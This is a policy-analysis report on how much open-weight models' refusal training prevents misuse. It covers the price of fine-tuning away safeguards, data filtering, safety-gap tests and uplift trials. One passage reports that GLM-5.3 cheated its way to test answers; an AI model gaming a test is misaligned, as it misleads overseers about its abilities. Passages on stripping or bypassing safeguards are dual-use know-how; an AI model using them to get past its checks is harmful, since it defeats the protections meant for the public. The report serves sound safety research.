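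Some costs don't shrink when people share a copy. Each user has to find it, may get worse results from it, and runs the risk that a file from a stranger contains malware. If these costs come to $8 for a typical user, the added cost per user stays close to $8 however many people download the copy.

Hardware is also a cost for each user, but it counts only if the refusal is the reason the user needs it. A person who already runs the official model on a home computer can usually run the safety-removed copy on the same machine. Someone who used the official model through a website would have to buy or rent hardware, or find a host willing to run the safety-removed copy.

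*Security Without Detection* (2025) describes a defence for internet-connected devices that makes attackers spend computing power and time as they repeatedly seek access. Even under unfavourable assumptions, it deters attackers who value the target at less than $10,000. It does not deter states, whose extra costs are close to zero, or attackers who need only one successful attempt. Removing refusals from an open-weight model resembles that single attempt, because later requests take no extra effort.

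### The price of removing refusals

Published prices for removing a model's safety training are low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, gives the same price for cutting the refusal rate of a model that size to roughly 1%. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation in which researchers needed less than $500 of computing for the much larger Kimi K2.5. These figures exclude the researchers' skill and working time.

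Removal is also quick. CTC West Point reports that people have stripped the guardrails from large open-weight models within days of release. The process is less certain to work on the largest models and often makes them perform worse.

This loss of quality may protect more than the price of removal does, because each user bears the whole loss but only a share of the price. Suppose a fraud worth $1,000 would succeed 50% of the time with an unguarded model, but 45% of the time with a copy damaged by safety removal. The damage would cost each fraudster $50 on average, a hundred times their $0.50 share of the price of removal.

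The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that the resources needed to bypass safeguards are falling relative to those needed to build and maintain them. However, its main example is the poisoning of training data, not the removal of refusals.

### Making safeguards harder to undo

Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove with tamper-resistant training, which aims to preserve them when someone modifies the model. Its inventors often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test these kinds of methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Casper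 and colleagues, even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Filtering the pre-training data instead keeps the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The filter first flagged documents by keyword, letting more than nine in ten through. In one version, a small AI classifier then judged the flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

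The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards added after pre-training lasted less than a tenth as long.

However, 10,000 steps cost little. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing if the misuser already has suitable data.

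O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a misuser might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. But here too, only one person has to pay, since anyone who retrains a filtered model can publish the result.

The need for data is a weaker obstacle where the science is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that analyse proteins instead of text, and left viral proteins out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost was $47 to $79, about three to six times the cost for a model roughly a fifth as large. Maiwald and colleagues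 therefore think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

A newer method adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, the model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much further training as one that was only filtered, though both amounts were small (about 2.1 million tokens against 0.1 million). At about a tenth of that size, it needed only three times as much. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject to medicine that the researchers wanted to preserve.

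| Safeguard | Model | Computing cost of undoing it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* |
| Refusal training | Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 | Nexairi |
| Filtered pre-training data | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Under $100, with data to hand | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtered pre-training data | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79, with data to hand | Maiwald and colleagues |

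The models differ too much in size to rank the safeguards by these prices. For models of the same size, filtering takes far more training to undo than refusal training does. But an ordinary person could pay any of the four prices, so the cost of the data is the larger financial barrier to undoing filtering.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer, which a search tool might provide. They note that a person with such a tool could read the passage without the model. Human experts search better than novices, and models that know more about a subject may too, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. They also report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

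O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for keeping out precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. That would explain why filtering gives so little lasting protection against broad tendencies such as toxicity, which require no special facts.

### From the strength of a safeguard to expected harm

A price for removal is not yet an estimate of harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a way to get from one to the other, using time instead of money. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who attempt large-scale harm, and it calculates the expected harm per year as:

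expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the model and for one with an unguarded version. The developer then pays a red team of testers to try to get past the safeguards, and records the time E(r) they need to get r harmful requests through. If a novice makes Q requests per day with the unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days.

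Comparing the expected harm in these three cases gives the marginal risk and the protection from the safeguards, by the same subtractions as before.

Suppose a novice's project takes 30 eight-hour working days and 80 harmful requests with an unguarded model, and always succeeds if finished. Novices vary evenly in how long they will work before giving up, from 0 to 100 days, so 70% of them finish. If safeguards add an hour to each request, the project takes 40 days and 60% finish, which reduces the harm by 14%. If the novice can instead spend one hour finding a copy with the safeguards removed that works just as well, the project takes 30 days and one hour, and the harm falls by about 0.2%.

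Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for closed models. In one of its simulations, someone discovers a way past the safeguards that works for every request, but the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to complete their projects. A developer who can act within a month would therefore respond in time. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond this way once people have downloaded it.

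The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Attempts are not independent when someone shares a copy of the model with its safety training removed, because that person's work shortens everyone else's project. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say the case is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm, which would include many scams and fake sexual images.

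### Delay, detection and safe defaults

Delay can prevent harm if defenders use the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that cyber defenders have a short window before today's most advanced hacking capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. That window exists mainly because open models lag behind closed ones. Refusal training extends it only until someone produces a good copy of the model with the safety training removed, which can happen within days.

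Delaying misusers by a few days prevents some harm, but usually not much. Suppose misusers would do 100 units of harm a month with a new model until software companies finish fixing their software, six months after the model's release. If refusals delay every misuser by five days, they prevent about 17 of the 600 units, or 3%. If the companies needed only ten days, the same delay would prevent half the harm.

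Refusals might also expose offenders, because people who look for a way round them may ask on forums, pay a seller or try a closed model that monitors its users. The risk of getting caught adds to their costs. For someone who judges that risk accurately, an extra 1% chance of a $5,000 fine is an expected cost of $50. But refusals can also make detection less likely if they push a misuser from a hosted service that kept records to a stripped model on private hardware. CTC West Point notes that such a model has no account, no logs and no provider able to withdraw access.

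The argument for safe defaults concerns people who aren't trying to bypass safeguards. Downstream developers can build safeguards into their products even if those safeguards are removable, as the UK AI Security Institute notes of content filters. A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model gets the model's refusals without extra work. Pupils who use the website can't change the weights, so they have to go elsewhere for answers the model refuses to give.

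Companies can lose these defaults by accident when they train a model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which even harmless training data weakened safety training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly eroded a safeguard added after pre-training, while models whose pre-training data had been filtered still lacked the removed knowledge. A company that customises a model should therefore retest the model's refusals before release.

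### Objections to relying on refusals

Refusals also burden legitimate users. If refusing a type of request costs 10,000 of them $2 worth of time each, it has to prevent more than $20,000 of harm to be worthwhile. Developers can't easily spare these users, because a model usually can't check who is asking. CTC West Point describes a test of 27 models in which compliance with terrorism-related requests rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason changed from an openly harmful purpose to research. Making refusals strict enough to stop more people who lie about their purpose would also hamper more genuine researchers.

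Defenders of refusal training can reply that honest users can get a safety-removed copy too, but this helps honest users only to the extent that refusals are easy for everyone to avoid. A hospital or bank may also forbid its staff to run software from an unknown source, which would make refusals harder for its security team to avoid than for a criminal.

Another objection is that refusals create false assurance. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful modification before release. They warn that the lack of common tests may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. In the earlier example of three versions of the same year, refusal training prevented 20 units of harm, but releasing the model with refusals added 80 units compared with not releasing it. If the developer released the model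 only because its refusals were reassuring, the training raised harm by 80 units.

The remedy is to test a modified copy and publish its results alongside those of the official model. Refusals would still protect ordinary users, but the developer would base the release decision on what the model can do without refusals. This would not help if the developer ignored the modified copy's results or if the modification was too weak.

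Another objection is that refusals don't stop the people of most concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out highly motivated actors as a concern. The threshold formula supports this objection where the expected gain is large. But dangerous people don't necessarily have large budgets or plan carefully, and some may give up even when the expected gain would justify continuing.

CTC West Point cites an argument that terrorists have historically favoured tools that are accessible, cheap and simple. If so, even a modest obstacle to using AI could send some of them back to older methods. But the article treats this preference as a reason for more concern, because a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is also cheap, simple and hard to detect. The obstacle therefore works only while finding and running such a model is more trouble than using the older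 methods.

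## Tests that compare a model with and without refusals against its rivals

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate part of the value of its refusal training by giving the same dangerous-capability tasks to the model, a version of it that doesn't refuse, and the best models already available. This takes computing power and specialist knowledge, but doesn't require observing people who misuse models.

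### What the scores measure

The version without refusals usually completes more of the tasks than the official release. The difference, called the safety gap, shows how much help the refusals withhold. The switching loss is the performance a misuser gives up by moving from the version without refusals to the best alternative.

Suppose the official release completes 5% of a set of harmful tasks, a version without refusals completes 60%, and the best alternative completes 50%. The safety gap is 55 percentage points, but the switching loss is 10. If these scores were real chances of success, p would be 0.60 and q would be 0.50 in the formula for the prevented fraction. Even if every misuser switched after a refusal, the refusals would prevent 17% of the successes among blocked attempts (1 − 0.50/0.60).

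Testers also have to get past the rival models' refusals, since a misuser would try to. Otherwise a capable rival that refuses looks like a poor substitute, and the estimated switching loss is too high.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches and open-weight models without safety training were enough to solve most existing safety tests. On such tests, the switching loss will be close to zero whichever models are compared. Other tests contain questions that models don't refuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, covers knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but the questions are mostly harmless. Two of Anthropic's Claude models with strong safety training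 answered more than 99.9% of them.

A test that measures both differences at once needs questions that guarded models refuse, strong models without refusals can answer, and weaker models get wrong. Such questions are hard to produce. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidates and ended up with 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI came close to this design in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a model that someone else has published.

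OpenAI made a copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. It then used its most effective training techniques to make copies as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The biology copy also learned to use a web browser better.

OpenAI tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much web browsing might add to an open model. For the closed-model comparison in biology, it used a version of its o3 model without refusals to represent the most that a misuser could get from a closed model.

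| Biology test | What it measures | Biology copy against open rivals | Biology copy against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
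| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems with real protocols that are not online | Clearly better than all three | Worse |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused. Human experts scored about 20%, and the biology copy scored higher than they did. Someone who tested only the official release might have concluded that gpt-oss was useless for this purpose. The difference between the two models' scores slightly overstates the safety gap because the copy had also learned some biology, though OpenAI attributes most of its improvement to compliance and the web browser.

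Yet the switching loss on this test was roughly zero, because all three open rivals did about as well as the biology copy once OpenAI had got past their refusals. The refusals in gpt-oss blocked a great deal of help, but a misuser willing to switch models could have got nearly all of it from a rival.

On TroubleshootingBench, by contrast, gpt-oss beat the open rivals even without extra training, so a misuser would have got worse help by switching to one of them. But the questions were harmless, so gpt-oss's refusals withheld almost nothing. None of the four tests showed refusals withholding help that the open rivals could not give.

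OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the modified copies performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, so the gap between the modified copies and the best other open model may have been smaller.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested models on capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated computer networks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to break into software to find a hidden string of text. The released gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so refusals did not lower its scores. Extra training improved results on the professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless OpenAI gave them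 hints. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 here, so the results don't show what a misuser would have lost by switching to another open model.

The most important limitation is that OpenAI didn't give the open rivals the same extra training or tools, so it compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals in roughly their ordinary state. The attacker in the study could have spent the same seven-figure sum on Kimi K2 and might have ended up with a more capable model than these scores suggest.

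This bias makes the rivals look weaker than they are, which exaggerates both the marginal risk of gpt-oss and the value of its refusals. It therefore doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk, but it would weaken any claim that the refusals prevented a lot of harm.

OpenAI may have underestimated its own model for other reasons. The specialist training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI didn't restore the biology texts it had filtered out before pre-training. Some differences between models were small enough to be noise. OpenAI was testing a model it hoped to release. It cautioned that a series of releases could add up to a large risk even if each one added little.

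### How the safety gap changes with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety gap in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, which Dombrowski and colleagues could not find and thought risky to publish, so they used two indirect measures. The first is compliance, the share of harmful questions that a model answers instead of refusing. They had an AI model write 283 such questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. The second is accuracy on WMDP. They multiply compliance by accuracy to get a score they call effective dangerous capabilities. A model that complies with 80% of harmful questions and answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly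 scores 68%.

The table gives this product for biology, calculated from their results for one way of removing safeguards that they applied to all ten models.

| Model | Official release | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1% | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2% | 47% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 53% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 15% | 64% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 38% | 23% |
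| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 18% | 77% |

The gap for Llama grows from 32 points in the smallest model to 65 in the largest, but not steadily. The official 70-billion-parameter version is more dangerous than the 8-billion version once its safeguards are removed, but its gap is narrower because it refuses less often than the others.

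In the Qwen family, much of the growth in the safety gap comes from the larger official releases refusing more. The smallest official model complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions, and the largest with 21%. The smallest therefore had few refusals to remove, and the modification only made it worse. The safety gap can widen because larger models know more or because their official versions refuse more.

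The modified copy's value to misusers depends on how much worse it is than the original. The method in the table reduced the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, but less in large models. The smallest Llama model fell from 80% to 58%, and the largest from 97% to 92%. Another method raised the 70-billion-parameter model's compliance to 99% without changing its quality. In the formula, b can therefore be practically equal to p.

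Dombrowski and colleagues also measured the accidental loss of refusals. A short round of further training on only safe answers raised the largest Llama model's compliance with harmful biology questions from 3% to 60%. A company that published such a model or offered it online would unintentionally create a substitute that misusers could use.

The study's figures allow a rough comparison between the families, though the study doesn't measure switching loss. With safeguards removed, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model answered 85% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 84%. By this measure, a misuser blocked by Llama could switch to that Qwen model, which is less than a fifth of the size, and lose one percentage point of accuracy. Even the official 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, complied with 75% of the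 harmful questions and answered 67% of the WMDP questions correctly.

These comparisons probably make the models look more alike than they are. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would get about 25%. Brown and colleagues found that, across ten models, WMDP biology scores correlated with general biology ability at only 0.11, while scores on their own, harder questions correlated at 0.94. A one-point difference on WMDP could therefore correspond to a much larger difference in work that requires reasoning. Dombrowski and colleagues also say that their product may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

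### Comparisons of open models released in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in building attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software. The closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

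GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build attacks step by step. Its safeguards blocked none of this work, which is what an attacker would value most, though a count of refused questions would have made them look fairly good. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones.

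CAISI didn't test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and it regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This hardly matters for building attacks, since removing refusals would make little difference to a model that never refuses the task. In biology, the size of the safety gap is unknown without that test.

A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a few days before the planned release of its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. They also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached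 step 28.5.

If Kimi K3 had refused all the ExploitBench tasks and nobody could have removed those refusals, a misuser who went back to GLM-5.2 would have lost 8 points, a quarter of Kimi K3's score. In fact, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so misusers had no need to switch.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai published a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Of the safeguards Baptista and Chen report, only the training to reject malicious tasks is built into the weights. The others are systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

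GLM-5.3's refusal training seems to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to favour closed models. But the techniques did not change the model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another US House committee, estimates that the computing needed to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards completely costs a few thousand dollars.

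*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox before security fixes had reached users. An attack could be built for about $1,000 of computing. The model's test scores should be read with some caution, however, because *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some of its answers by breaking the rules of the test.

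None of the comparisons for which details are available covers the whole design:

| Model tested | Version without refusals | Open-weight rivals | Closed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology | Yes | Three, without extra training | o3 |
| gpt-oss, cybersecurity | Yes | None | o3 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | Yes | Only each other | None |
| GLM-5.2 | No | DeepSeek V4 Pro and others | Several |
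| Kimi K3 | None reported | GLM-5.2 | Several |

The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to test the worst misuse of an open-weight model before release, including after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. A developer would have to run the same tests on rival models to measure the value of refusals.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

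The lag of open models determines how long a closed model's refusals keep their value against people who switch. Suppose 60% of attempts at a certain attack would succeed with help from a closed model released in January, and 40% would succeed with help from the best unguarded open model. The closed model's refusals then prevent a third of the successes among people who switch. If an open model without effective refusals reaches 60% in July, the closed model's refusals no longer prevent any of them. With a lag of three months instead of six, the refusals would keep their value for half as long.

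Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by ability and method. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months for models released in the first half of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI is more confident in the result from the short tasks because there are far more of them. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

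In general abilities, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the lag at four months. Bengio and colleagues estimate 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

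Sources disagree about how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cyber abilities from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The House Homeland Security Committee rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. It cites a finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lag may simply be shorter for building attacks than for the wider range of skills in the index. It could also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training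 a model on another model's outputs.

The lag adds much more value to the refusals of closed models than to those of open ones. A misuser blocked by an open-weight model can look for a copy of the same model with its safety training removed, while one blocked by a closed model has to use something older or weaker. An open model's lead over older open models therefore adds value to its refusals only if misusers can't find or run such a copy, which is more likely with a model as large as Kimi K3 than with one that fits on a laptop.

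A lag in months also leaves out price. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For work that an older or weaker model can do, a misuser who switches may lose nothing and save money. Misusers can also use a weak unguarded model alongside a strong guarded one, not only in place of it, as Brown and colleagues found.

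### From test scores to harm

Tests of models can help to estimate p, b and q, the chances of success with different tools. They give no information about r and s, the shares of blocked misusers who remove the refusals or switch to a substitute. Suppose that Kimi K3 refused all harmful tasks, that the ExploitBench scores of 32% and 24% were real chances of success, and that a safety-removed copy worked as well as the original. The prevented fraction would then depend entirely on what people do:

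- If everyone uses the safety-removed copy, the refusals prevent nothing.
- If everyone switches to GLM-5.2, they prevent 25%.
- If half switch to GLM-5.2 and half give up, they prevent 63%.

Running more tests on the two models would not narrow this range.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so its scores also aren't real chances of success. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome on the test. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker who needs that ability would gain nothing from Kimi K3's partial progress or its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

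The value of a point also depends on whether an attacker can try again. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable closed model did so in seven of ten. If a single failure alerts the defenders, having to use Kimi K3 instead of that closed model cuts an attacker's chance of success from 70% to 10%, a relative drop of 86%. If the attacker can make ten independent attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success falls from almost 100% to 65%, a relative drop of about 35%. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results can't show which case is more realistic.

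OpenAI made a similar point about gpt-oss. It estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. A well-resourced attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Test scores are an even weaker guide to actual harm in biology, because someone with a correct written answer must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The biology copy of gpt-oss beat human experts at writing answers about biological threats, but not at finding errors in a laboratory protocol.

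## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

Researchers run uplift trials to measure what people can do with a model's answers. They assign volunteers at random to two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. One group can use the internet and an AI model, while the other can use only the internet. If 12 of 100 people succeed with the model and 8 of 100 without it, the uplift is four percentage points.

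The control group in an uplift trial gets the internet because someone who wanted to cause harm would still have a search engine without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls it the most easily accessible alternative. The trial therefore accounts for one substitute, but not for other AI models.

### Early trials and what overtook them

Two trials from 2024 found little or no uplift. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a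 trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. People with the model gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the difference was not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. RAND's teams encountered refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails.

Neither result is much evidence about current models. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and by 2025 a similar exercise had a different result. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Gupta and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.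 Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so these ratios are very uncertain.

Few developers have published anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although it leaves out OpenAI's study of GPT-4. It lists none for the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

### Novices in the laboratory

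The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

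In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

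Other outcomes slightly favoured the models. In growing human cells, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Active Site ran its trial with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. These classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so turning them off does not remove a model's refusal training. The trial therefore tested partly guarded models.

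Mistakes by mid-2025 models explain part of the poor result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared participants' conversations with their laboratory notebooks. In one task, 27 of the 60 people with AI used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt, although 56 had seemed to choose the right ones. Four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

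Two smaller trials add little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten staff members at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift, because even the control group did well on the fairly basic tasks.

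### Written tasks

Uplift is much clearer on tasks that people can do at a computer. SecureBio and Scale AI gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI models. Its headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) refers to the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI models.

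In the one test set where the AI group showed no gain, all participants received the key scientific paper in advance. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Much of the models' value in the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right information, although a missing instruction and some refusals also affected the results in this set.

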